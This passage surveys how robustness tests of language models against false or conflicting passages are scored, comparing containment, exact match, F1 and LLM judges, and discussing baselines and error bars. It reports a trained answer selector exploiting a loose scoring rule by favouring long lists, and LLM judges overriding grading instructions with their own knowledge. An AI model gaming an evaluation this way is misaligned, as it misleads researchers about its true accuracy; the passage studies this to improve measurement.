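Containment has a more serious problem with false context because it accepts replies that mention the gold answer but reject it, such as "Taiwan, not Germany". Tran points out the same weakness with the reply "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which counts as correct when the gold answer is Edward Hopper. To catch such replies, Tran had a language model read Mistral's long replies in full and searched the other models' replies for negations.

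Replies that report both sources cause the same problem. Pham Van and Tran's system gives both answers before it chooses one. With false contexts and the Qwen model, 63.6% of full replies contained a correct name, but the chosen answer was correct only about 40% of the time. The 40% follows from the system's overall score and its rates of wrong answers with and without a warning. Applying containment to the full replies would overstate the system's accuracy by more than 20 points.

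Some researchers also accept a reply if the gold answer contains it. This is useful when a model answers "Elway" instead of "John Elway", but it would also accept "rain" for "infrequent rain". *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) tested the effect of this rule by rescoring a small Llama model's answers to 35,821 questions. Requiring the reply to contain the gold answer lowered the score by 0.31 points for the paper's own training method, 1.48 for the untrained model and 1.24 for a rival method. The ranking stayed the same, but the paper's method now led the rival by 6.3 points instead of 5.4.

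Containment can work well if the replies are short. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025), which studies attacks that insert false information into a model's prompt, reports a manual check of 200 random containment verdicts. The check found no errors, so the true error rate is probably below about 1.5%. As instructed, the models gave brief answers, such as "York" or "Birmingham", with no negations or lists. But when every reply is just a name, exact match would give nearly the same results.

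### How a loose rule misled its own designers

Pham Van and Tran used containment both to train their system's selector and to test the results. Any reply containing a correct name counted as correct, so the selector learned to prefer long candidates that listed several entities. This is a particular risk in tests of conflicting sources, where a reply that lists both answers is always counted as correct if either source is right.

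Under strict matching, the system's score with Qwen fell from 48.9 to 19.2, while the other methods' scores changed by only a few points. Of the system's answers that counted as correct under containment matching, 435 were longer than six words, compared with 32 for the ordinary prompt.

In the revised scoring, a language model that isn't given the gold answer shortens every reply that contains a list or has more than four words. A program then compares the result with the gold answer, allowing at most three extra words. The final system scores 45.3 under this scoring.

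It isn't clear how much of the fall to 19.2 came from the selector exploiting the rule. When Pham Van and Tran retrained the final selector with the old, looser labels but kept the shortening step, the score stayed at 45.3 with Qwen and fell by 1.4 points with Llama. Some of the long replies that strict matching rejected may therefore have given the right answer. But the retrained selector chose among shortened candidates, so it had less opportunity to exploit the labels.

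The new rule can still count a wrong answer as correct. If the gold answer is "Germany", the reply "Taiwan not Germany", without a comma, would pass because it is too short for the shortening step and adds only two words to the gold answer. Such replies are probably rare, but they are most likely when a model is rejecting one of two sources.

Another scoring error made the ordinary prompt, a competing method, look worse. This prompt asked for possible answers in order, separated by a vertical bar, and the scoring program kept only the first. Llama often used the bar differently. When asked for a dose of the drug Piqray, it wrote "Piqray | 300 MG", and the program kept only "Piqray". On ClashEval, 95.6% of Llama's answers contained a bar, compared with 1.2% of Qwen's. Scoring the whole answer raised Llama's result with the ordinary prompt on GRACE from 14.0 to 27.5. The new system scored 35.0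 with Llama, so the error would have increased its lead from 7.5 points to 21.

The third flaw was a clerical error. Two output files weren't labeled with the method that produced them, and one overwrote the other during scoring, but the researchers noticed before reporting any of the affected numbers. They recommend comparing answer lengths across methods, a simple check that would have exposed the selector's long lists. Comparing answer lengths between clean and false contexts would also show whether a passage had changed a model's style.

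### Why researchers still use exact match and F1

Exact match and F1 are reproducible and take little compute, and neither checks whether an answer is true. If a benchmark counts "Taiwan" as the correct answer to an edited passage, exact match marks it correct, whereas a language model grading the answer might mark it wrong because the US fought Germany.

Language models are not necessarily better graders. Before the experiment, Tran set a minimum standard for a language-model grader, and kept containment as the main score when the grader failed to meet it.

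Exact match is also useful for checking results from another grading method. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer and let them complete it. A language model graded the replies, and accuracy rose for every model tested. The researchers worried that the grader might favour any reply that began correctly, so they rescored the replies with exact match and F1. Both scores also rose for every model and language. Exact match is the stronger confirmation because supplying "John" raises F1 against "John Elway" even if the model continues with the wrong surname.

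*ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) also uses F1 as a main score for conflicting context, on CONFLICTBANK and RAMDocs. On RAMDocs, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 58.7 with the paper's method, compared with 53.3 with ordinary reinforcement learning. That gain could come from fewer false answers, more complete answers or fewer unnecessary words, and F1 alone can't distinguish them. The training reward is exact match, which gives 0 to both misled answers and abstentions, so a model never gains by abstaining instead of guessing.

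### Reporting four outcomes

A robustness test can avoid most of these problems by comparing each reply with the false answer as well as the gold one, and reporting four shares that add up to 100%:

- **Correct:** the reply settles on the gold answer.
- **Misled:** the reply settles on the answer that the misleading context supports.
- **Abstained:** the reply declines to answer.
- **Other:** everything else, including unrelated errors and replies that give both answers without choosing.

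ClashEval and MisleadQA already come close to this. Three invented systems show why all four shares are useful:

| System | Correct | Misled | Abstained | Other | EM | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

EM doesn't distinguish between models A, B and C. Subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of correct ones ranks B as the safest but gives A and C the same score, even though they have different problems. A needs help with false passages, while C may be confused by the passage or may give answers in the wrong format.

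Readers can also calculate the older measures from the four shares. For example, with the original answer as gold, the memorization ratio is correct / (correct + misled). Someone who thinks a model should follow its context can read the "misled" column as the success rate. This matters in MisleadQA, where the model is instructed to use only applicable passages. When the false passage is the only one, following that instruction means answering with the lure.

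The false answer needs a list of alternative names, just as the gold answer does. Longpre and colleagues read 40 answers that exact match had classed as "other" after corpus substitution, meaning neither the original answer nor the substitute. Of these, 7.5% were the original and 12.5% were the substitute in different wording, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam". For the RoBERTa model that copies its answers, the figures were 10% and 25%. In both cases, exact match missed more answers that followed the edited passage than answers that kept the original.

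When a reply mentions both answers, a person or program still has to decide which one counts as the model's answer. Asking for a short final answer on a separate line makes this easier, provided every system gets the same instruction. A multiple-choice test avoids the problem, but it shows the model the correct answer among the options and allows lucky guesses.

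## Can a language model grade the answers more reliably?

When given a true gold answer, recent LLM judges agree with people much more closely than exact match or F1 does. But when a benchmark counts a false answer as correct, many judges reject replies that match it, so a model that follows its passages can appear to ignore them.

### What the judge sees

An LLM judge gets a prompt containing the question, the gold answer and the system's reply, and returns a verdict. The usual prompt comes from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, as Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) note in *Judging Against the Reference*. With this prompt, the judge can grade a reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One of the prompt's examples asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. The reply "sasha and malia obama" is correct, "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect, and "I don't know" is not attempted.

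These instructions cover several cases that word matching gets wrong. Word order and phrasing don't matter, a reply that adds a wrong answer to the right one is marked wrong, and abstentions are counted separately from errors. However, the prompt doesn't separate answers misled by the context from other wrong answers.

### Agreement with people on ordinary questions

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, compared several graders with people. The people graded 1,288 answers, which eight open-weight models had given to 161 questions from four reading-comprehension datasets. The correlations with the human verdicts (1 is perfect, 0 is no relationship) were:

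| Grader | Correlation |
|---|---|
| EM | 0.22 |
| F1, with 0.5 as the pass mark | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, without the passage | 0.91 |

The figure for EM is probably too low, because the sample seems to contain unusually few exact matches. None of Llama 3.1 70B's answers in the sample matched the gold answer exactly, although its EM was 61.0 on one of the four datasets and 34.2 on another. Also, only one person graded each answer.

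The best judge did poorly on questions about occupations, with a correlation of 0.35 on 72 answers. For example, the gold answer to a question about which profession two people shared was "actor". The judge accepted a reply that listed five professions, but the human grader rejected it. This matters for tests with false context, where replies may list several answers.

Ho and colleagues started with 200 questions and dropped 39 because their gold answers were wrong, so the results don't show how judges handle a wrong gold answer.

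Newer judges do better still. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) used 755 questions about solar cells whose answers a program can calculate from a database, so checking the judges' verdicts required no human graders. Six systems produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were right. With the gold answer and the permitted margin of error in its prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 99.4% of the 4,530 answers correctly. Two smaller judges, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, scored 88.4% and 85.0%.

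### Judging without a gold answer

Some researchers ask a judge to assess a reply without giving it a gold answer. This is a harder task, because the judge has to know or work out the answer itself. Claude Opus 5.5 then agreed with the database on 84.9% of the answers. That sounds respectable, but a judge that marked everything wrong would agree on 79.6%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance,

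κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Claude's kappa was 0.98 when it was given the gold answer and 0.56 when it wasn't. Giving it the passages the systems had retrieved raised the 0.56 only to 0.58, partly because many questions asked for a statistic over far more papers than the passages covered. Without the gold answer, Qwen3-14B gave first place to a system that used no passages, though only 4.2% of that system's answers were right.

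These errors can cancel out in the average. With the retrieved passages, Claude's verdicts implied an overall accuracy of 20.8%, almost exactly the true figure, even though Claude had rejected a third of the right answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap on mathematics problems. On a scale similar to kappa, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.98 for agreement with a rule-based checker when it had the gold answer and 0.72 when it didn't. A Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the gold answer, since a small model can compare two answers even if it couldn't have solved the problem.

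### Replacing the gold answer with a false one

If judges only compared answers, it wouldn't matter whether the gold answer was true. Lee and colleagues tested this with thirteen judges and questions from four datasets, including the open-domain version of Natural Questions (NQ-Open). One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The true answer is Shere Khan, and the false one is Bing Russell, a name taken at random from the other answers in the dataset. GPT-4o wrote a sentence giving each answer, and the judges graded both sentences against both gold answers:

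| Gold answer supplied | Reply names | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | correct |

A judge's accuracy with true gold answers is its average over the first two rows, and its accuracy with false ones is its average over the last two. The accuracy gap is the difference:

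gap = accuracy with true gold answers − accuracy with false gold answers

A gap of 0 means that the judge grades equally well whether or not the gold answer is true.

All thirteen judges were between 93.9% and 98.7% accurate when given true gold answers from NQ-Open. The next table shows how eight of them did when the gold answers were false. The first two columns of figures are for random swaps like Bing Russell. For plausible swaps, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as Jens Lehmann instead of Gianluigi Buffon for the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup.

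| Judge | Matching reply accepted | True answer rejected | Gap, random swaps | Gap, plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 91.7% | 37.3 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 91.8% | 27.2 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 74.9% | 64.6% | 24.2 | 5.3 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 54.1% | 94.9% | 23.7 | 3.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 50.6% | 88.7% | 28.9 | 5.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 96.2% | 70.7% | 14.6 | 1.9 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 98.2% | 83.6% | 7.2 | 2.1 |
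| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 92.6% | 2.8 | 1.2 |

(The gap of 7.2 is the one that Lee and colleagues report. Their figures for the four pairings imply 7.9.)

GPT-4o accepted barely a quarter of the replies that matched the false gold answer. Nine of the ten judges without a reasoning mode wrongly rejected matching replies more often than they wrongly accepted the true answer when the gold answer was false. The tenth, Qwen-2.5-72B, and the three reasoning judges made the second error more often.

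The gaps were larger for random swaps than for plausible ones. Similarly, models in ClashEval resisted large distortions more than small ones. The gaps also varied by dataset. For random swaps, GPT-4o's gap was 48.7 points on SciQ, a set of school science questions, and 27.1 points on PopQA.

### The role of the judge's own knowledge

To test whether the judges were relying on prior knowledge, Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the false gold answer. The gap nearly disappeared. This suggests that the judges could do the task and failed mainly when the gold answer contradicted their prior knowledge. But the judges also had less knowledge relevant to these questions, which could have reduced the gap by itself. Under either explanation, the judge's knowledge causes the gap. The gap was also smaller for facts that change quickly, which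 a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

Sun and colleagues noticed the same problem in a much smaller test. On 50 examples, agreement between GPT-4o and human graders had a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. One question asked whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the gold answer was "Yes". The reply was also yes, but it repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous.

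If a question is ambiguous, a judge can also accept a reply that conflicts with a correct gold answer. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash by hand and found one error. Gemini had accepted a reply that answered a more obvious reading of the question than the intended one and didn't match the gold answer.

### Do better prompts help?

Lee and colleagues tried four other prompts with GPT-4o. These are its gaps on NQ-Open:

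| Prompt | Random swaps | Plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 |
| Told to use only the supplied gold answer | 22.5 | 11.2 |
| Shown examples with false gold answers | 33.3 | 15.6 |
| Told to reason step by step | 40.3 | 8.1 |
| Step by step, majority of several verdicts | 42.7 | 7.1 |

The direct instruction helped most with random swaps, but more than half of the gap remained. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for plausible swaps but increased it for random ones, from 48.7 to 66.2 points on SciQ.

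The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all of them, the judge had relied on its own knowledge instead of the gold answer. In the Mowgli case, it wrote that the gold answer was incorrect and should be Shere Khan, then marked the reply that named Bing Russell wrong. Writing out the steps let GPT-4o detect that the gold answer was false, which led it to ignore the instructions.

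### Do larger or newer judges help?

Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists as models get larger. This was true of the judges without a reasoning mode. Qwen-3-30B had a larger gap than Qwen-3-4B, and Qwen-2.5-32B had a larger gap than Qwen-2.5-7B (30.4 versus 23.7).

The reasoning judges don't fit this conclusion. Qwen-3-30B's gap was 28.9 points without reasoning and 7.2 with it, and GPT-5 lost only 2.8. Among the reasoning versions of Qwen-3, the larger model did better by 7 points on NQ-Open and by 26 on SciQ. The smaller one still lost 40.0 points on SciQ. Asking GPT-4o to reason made things worse, so the improvement probably comes from how the newer models were trained, not just from the extra text they write before the verdict.

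Sun and colleagues suspect that stronger models could be more biased as judges, but they infer this from how GPT-5.2 answers questions rather than from a test of its grading. One of their two reasons is that GPT-5.2 often followed a passage when told to use only its own knowledge. But a judge with that habit would be more likely to accept a false gold answer, as the grading task requires. Lee and colleagues' result for GPT-5 is more direct evidence and suggests improvement, though they did not test any model released in 2026.

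### When the benchmark's gold answer is false

The failure matters most for benchmarks that count the passage's answer as correct, such as those built with Longpre and colleagues' method. Their main test, corpus substitution, uses false answers chosen the same way as those in the random swaps that judges handled worst.

Suppose every reply gives either the substitute or the original answer, and a share *s* gives the substitute. If the judge accepts a share *a* of the replies that match the false gold answer and a share *b* of the others, the reported score is

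*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

With the acceptance rates from NQ-Open, two systems that follow the passage on 80% and 40% of the questions would score:

| Judge | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 80 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 23 | 16 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 82 | 49 |
| GPT-5 | 80 | 44 |

GPT-4o would shrink a 40-point difference between the two systems to about 7 points. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B would score the first system about right but score the second, which more often ignores the passage, too high. Errors in practice might be smaller, because the judges in this test weren't given a passage that could explain the odd gold answer.

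The problem mostly goes away when the gold answer is the real-world one, as in ClashEval, because a judge's knowledge usually agrees with it. It is also less of a concern for Shah and Ozgur's invented web, since a judge has no prior knowledge of companies that don't exist.

But even these benchmarks have this problem if they count misled answers separately. To check whether a wrong reply repeats the false passage, a researcher might run the judge again with the false answer in place of the gold one. GPT-4o accepted only 26.8% of matching replies when the reference answer was false, so many misled answers would be counted as unrelated errors. A safer prompt might show the judge both answers, labelled A and B, and ask which one the reply gives, without calling either correct, but none of these studies tested such a prompt.

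### Using exact match first

Many researchers combine the two methods by accepting exact matches automatically and sending only the other replies to a judge. Ho and colleagues found that this gave nearly the same scores as judging every reply, with fewer calls to the judge. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) uses the same procedure to grade answers to search questions.

Running exact match first also helps when the gold answer is false, because short replies that match it never reach the judge. Full-sentence replies still go to the judge, and all of the replies in Lee and colleagues' test were sentences.

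The judge's instructions can change which system comes first. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, graded Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, about half of them unanswerable. They used exact match first and then a judge, which awarded partial credit for agreement either with the gold answers or with the passage:

| Score | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
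|---|---|---|
| EM | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| EM, then a judge with the gold answers | 92.8 | 91.7 |
| EM, then a judge with the passage | 98.0 | 98.0 |

Gemini led on exact match, but Claude led once the judge had compared the remaining replies with the gold answers. The judge that was given the passage also accepted over 90% of both models' answers to questions that SQuAD 2.0 labels unanswerable. Either many of those labels are wrong or the judge was too lenient, and Sekharan and colleagues had no human graders to determine which. If the passage had been edited, this kind of judge would check whether a reply follows the passage, not whether it is true.

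### Small models trained to compare answers

A small model trained only to decide whether two answers are equivalent needs less computing power than a large language model. Bulian and colleagues trained an early one in 2022. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues trained a newer one with 210 million parameters on about a million replies that a large language model had labelled. People checked 3,212 labels and agreed with 97.5% of them.

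On SQuAD 2.0, the small model matched the large model's labels 89.3% of the time, compared with 72.3% for a word-overlap score and 81.1% for each of two general-purpose judges with 12 and 14 billion parameters. The small model takes about a fifth of a second per reply on a laptop processor.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also tried using the language model only when a program couldn't find the final answer in a reply. On reading-comprehension datasets, this raised accuracy from 73.0% to just 75.2%, compared with 89.2% when the model graded every reply. Most of the errors came from answers that the program had found but that were worded differently from the reference answer, so a combined method needs to send the model every reply that fails to match.

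They didn't test false gold answers. A small model has learned fewer facts that could conflict with a false gold answer, but it was trained on the verdicts of a large model that might reject one. One version is given only the gold answer and the reply, not the question. Its accuracy on reading comprehension was 5 points lower, but if the reply is just "Bing Russell", nothing in its input shows that the answer is false.

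## What controls does a robustness test need?

Even with a perfect scorer, a model's accuracy can fall for reasons unrelated to false or distracting text. For example, the model may never have known the answer, or the program that edits the passages may have a bug. Each of these controls checks a different explanation:

| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
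| Closed-book run | Asks the question without context | The model couldn't have answered on its own anyway |
| Clean-context run | Supplies the original passages | The model fails even with good passages |
| Irrelevant-context run | Supplies passages about something else | Any added passage would have had the same effect |
| Unaltered repeat | Repeats the clean test, using the editing program with no edits | The answers vary by chance, or the program has a bug |
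| Count of edits made | Compares the passages before and after editing | Some passages never changed |
| Human check | Has people answer the altered questions | The altered question no longer has a clear right answer |

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) used all of these controls except the human check, but only after an error spoiled the first version of the study.

### A baseline that wasn't clean

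Fasolino's test covers only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 49 questions, 37 of them distinct. The model reads three retrieved passages per question. A program alters none, one, two or all three passages by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting a negation such as "never". Testing each question with all three kinds of edit at all four levels of alteration takes 588 runs. In each run, the model answers once from the clean passages and once from the altered ones.

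At level zero, the program should change nothing, so the two answers should be equally good. In the first version, accuracy was 78.2% for the first answer and 69.4% for the second. The gap came from an off-by-one error that had put one corrupted passage in the supposedly clean baseline, but Fasolino attributed it to randomness in the model's wording and a strict scoring rule.

These are the shares of initially correct answers that the model lost, before and after the correction:

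| Altered passages | First version | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 19% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 33% | 54.0% |
| 3 | 44% | 72.0% |

(The first version gives losses as shares of all runs. Its column here follows from those figures and the clean scores.)

One altered passage seemed to lower the score by about 7 points against the faulty baseline, but it lowered the score by 35 points in the rerun. The baseline bug doesn't explain the whole difference, because the first version sorted runs by the number of edits requested and the rerun sorted them by the number made.

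An unaltered repeat is most useful if the researcher also compares individual answers, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average. In *perturber* (2026), one kind of small change to the wording of questions changed about fifty of each model's answers but barely affected accuracy. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) reports that a new random seed changed a model's answers on one dataset but not on another. Researchers therefore need a separate repeat for each dataset.

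### Edits requested and edits made

When Fasolino asked for number changes in all three passages, the program made them in only 6% of cases, presumably because many passages had no number to change. In the first version, swapping names had looked like the most harmful edit. It made the model lose a correct answer in 23.5% of runs, compared with 20.4% for numbers and 19.4% for negations. But the three groups contained different amounts of false text, and three new sets of runs didn't distinguish the effects of the edits either, so Fasolino withdrew the ranking.

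Sorting runs by the number of edits actually made is only a partial control. The program can swap only names and numbers that appear in the passage, so runs with three edits may come from different questions than runs with one.

The model repeated the false claim in 15.2% of cases for edits to names and numbers, and in 1.1% for negations. The 1.1% figure is a lower bound because the scoring program recognised a negation only by explicit cue words.

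The same doubt applies to a much larger test. In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) turned the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, into short reference documents. A language model then wrote twelve altered versions of each. Typing errors in the documents' numbers lowered accuracy by only 3.5 to 10.0 points, but this is weak evidence that models cope well with wrong numbers. Each document also names the letter of the correct option, which these edits left in place, and many answers to humanities questions probably contain no number. Yang and colleagues checked the format of the altered documents but don't report how many of the requested changes the language model made.

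### Choosing the baseline

*RAGStress* includes both a closed-book and a clean-context run, and the choice between them changes which models look robust. In the false documents, a wrong option replaces the right one:

| Model | No context | Clean | False | Drop from clean | Drop from no context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 25.0 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 47.2 | 34.5 |
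| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 49.5 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 70.1 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 71.4 | 15.1 |

(The last column follows from the others.)

Llama has the largest drop from the clean score but the second smallest from the closed-book score. Most of its 71 points came from questions it could answer only with the clean document. The false documents removed that help and also made Llama miss some questions it could answer without a document. Only those misses show false context overriding what the model had learned.

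However, the closed-book scores may be too low. The scoring program takes the first A, B, C or D in a reply as the answer, so a reply that opens with "Based on" could count as B. This might explain why Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Qwen3-32B without context.

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, combines the two baselines in one formula. It gives the share of the possible benefit that a model gets from a particular context:

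share = (score with this context − closed-book score) / (score with only the supporting passages − closed-book score)

Suppose two systems both score 60 with retrieved passages and 70 with only the supporting ones. If the first scores 10 without context, the retrieved passages add 50 points and the supporting passages alone add 60, so it gets 83% of the benefit. If the second scores 50 without context, the gains are 10 and 20 points, so it gets 50%. Xia requires all of a system's runs to use the same questions, model and scoring rule, because otherwise the subtraction would compare scores from different tests.

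The formula is meaningless when good passages don't help, as in Fasolino's test. The model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without context and 77.6% with clean context. That gap is about three of the 49 questions and could easily be chance, but there was no sign that retrieval helped. The questions were about well-known facts that the model had probably learned in training.

How much a model knows also depends on the dataset. Without a passage, the five models that Jin and colleagues tested answered between 24% and 32% of SQuAD questions and at least 60% of NQ-Swap questions. On SQuAD, most wrong answers after a false passage would therefore be to questions the model couldn't have answered without a passage.

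A clean passage should also resemble the false one in style. Luo and colleagues had one language model write documents for both the right and the wrong answers without indicating which answers were right. If models then rely more on one kind of document, the quality of the writing is unlikely to be the reason.

### How the instruction changes the test

An irrelevant passage serves as a control because it adds text that doesn't help answer the question but contains nothing false about it. According to Jeripity Venkata, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that adding a passage made six language models fail to use an answer they had learned in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. If a false passage does no more damage than an irrelevant one, its false content may not be the cause.

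In Fasolino's irrelevant-context run, the model abstained all 147 times, though it could answer most of the questions from memory. The prompt had told it to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and to say so if the context wasn't enough, so the abstentions were correct.

The instruction also affects the main result. Once a program has replaced the right answer in all three passages, a model that follows the prompt can only repeat the false answer or abstain. Because the prompt ruled out using knowledge from training, the 72% loss doesn't mean that false text overrode that knowledge. Much of the loss came from abstention. The model abstained more often, and repeated the false claims less often, when all three passages were altered than when fewer were.

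As with false passages, the right response to an irrelevant passage depends on the prompt:

| Instruction | Correct response to an irrelevant passage | Correct response to a false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the passage | Abstain | Give the passage's answer |
| Use your own knowledge, since the passage may be wrong | Answer from memory | Answer from memory |
| None | Answer from memory | Disputed |

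*RAGStress* uses the third kind of prompt, so its results show what models do by default. They can't be compared directly with Fasolino's, even for Llama 3.1 8B, which is in both studies.

A closed-book prompt has no passage, so it cannot sensibly tell a model to answer only from the passage. The closed-book and clean-context runs therefore often differ in their instructions as well as their context. A researcher can separate the two effects by also running the clean context with a neutral prompt.

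Small differences in layout also matter. Jeripity Venkata told GPT-5.5 that it had previously given a certain answer, then showed it a false sentence. The model followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time, compared with 84.0% when its earlier answer really was part of the conversation. The second version also introduced the sentence as a new source that disagreed, so the layout may not explain the whole difference.

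### Scoring only the questions a model first got right

Many studies drop the questions that a model got wrong at the start. This isolates the effect of the context, because the context can't have caused an error that was already there. But the result depends on what the model was given in the first run. Longpre and colleagues kept questions answered correctly with the original passage, which tests whether a model that can read the passage will follow an altered one. MisleadQA kept questions answered correctly without any passage, so it measures how often a model gives up what it seems to know.

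If a test counts only the questions a model first answered correctly, each model gets its own set of questions. On a four-option test, a model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest will get 40% right, and half of those will be lucky guesses. A model that knows 80% will get 85% right, and only about 6% of those will be lucky guesses. The first model will seem easier to mislead, even if both are equally likely to stick with the answers they know.

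Testing only the questions a model first answered correctly also makes its accuracy appear to drop, even if the altered context has no effect. If a model gets a question right half of the time, the question enters the test only when the first answer is right, but the second answer will be wrong half of the time. Asking the same questions again without altering them measures this effect directly. It was just 0.4% in Fasolino's rerun, but it could be much larger for a model whose answers vary more.

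Luo and colleagues avoided both problems by keeping only questions that all five of their models could reliably answer. Every model faced the same test, but the test was smaller and easier. Of 150 exam questions, 142 were suitable and 86 passed the filter. Adding a weaker model to the comparison would shrink the set further and could change the scores of the other five. Reporting results for all questions as well would show how much the selection affects the scores.

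### Counting questions instead of runs

Fasolino's 588 runs repeat the same questions, so their results are not independent. If the model doesn't know who built a bridge, for example, it may fail every time that question comes up. The rerun therefore uses a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data. Each round draws 37 questions at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the runs of each question drawn, and calculates the score. The interval is the middle 95% of the scores from 10,000 rounds.

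*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the same correction. If SE is the ordinary standard error and *n* is the number of answers, then

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*))

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores of two different answers from the same group, *s̄* is the mean score, and the sum runs over all such pairs, in both orders. If answers in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the error grows.

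Suppose a researcher runs 40 questions 12 times each, and the model gets half of the questions right every time and the other half wrong every time. Treating the 480 answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of about ±4.5 points. The correct interval is about ±15.5 points, the same as for 40 independent answers.

The correction is usually smaller, because answers in a group rarely agree completely. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, has 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups. Resampling whole groups made its intervals 11% to 27% wider and did not change the ranking of the models.

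*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, notes that questions about the same passage also form a group. One badly edited SQuAD paragraph can spoil several questions at once. Even the formula corrected for grouping may fail when there are very few questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the standard formulas, including the one for grouped questions, on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

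### Real revisions and artificial edits

Most tests use edits that no human writer would make. In *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026) instead used real changes to Wikipedia. They collected successive versions of the paragraphs used in SQuAD and kept the questions whose gold answers still appeared in the changed version.

In one example, a paragraph lists business leaders who attended the University of Chicago, and the question asks which of them was a CEO of Goldman Sachs. The answer is Jon Corzine. A later editor accidentally created a distractor by adding more names, including Jon Winkelried, a former chief operating officer of the bank. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B then changed their answer from Corzine to Winkelried.

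Such changes usually lowered scores only slightly. BERT and fifteen related models lost at most 1.5% of their F1 on either version of SQuAD. To find harder cases, Wu and colleagues collected questions that some of these models got right with one version of a paragraph and wrong with the other. The two resulting sets contain 234 and 442 questions. On the first, GPT-4o's score fell from 93.2% to 85.9%. Across both sets, language models lost between 4.4% and 28.3% of their original scores.

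These larger figures don't describe the effect of a typical revision, because Wu and colleagues selected the failures and chose which version to call the original so that there would be more of them. On four other datasets without this selection, the changes ranged from a 10% loss to a 3% gain.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether people could still answer the questions that models had failed. After real revisions, people answered 86% correctly. For comparison, the researchers took 50 model failures from each of sixteen kinds of artificial edit, including misspellings, deleted words, paraphrases and AddSent's distractors. People's accuracy on these ranged from 28% for AddSent to 74% for words split in two.

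The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of real revisions. The failures after real revisions came from BERT and related models, while those after artificial edits came from GPT-3.5, a stronger model. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes on sound questions, so broken questions make up a larger share of its failures.

Broken questions can be much more common among a model's failures than in the test as a whole. Suppose 10 of 100 altered questions are broken, and a model fails all of those and 9 of the other 90. Broken questions are then 10% of the test but 10 of the 19 failures, so a human check of a random sample would make the test look much sounder than a check of the failures. Jia and Liang checked failures, using sentences that had fooled BiDAF.

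The figures of 28% to 74% don't apply directly to tests that swap entities, because none of the sixteen artificial edits replaces the answer with another name. But such tests carry the same risk. In Longpre and colleagues' human check, people missed the expected answer in some of the edited passages, and they might miss it more often in the passages where models answered incorrectly.

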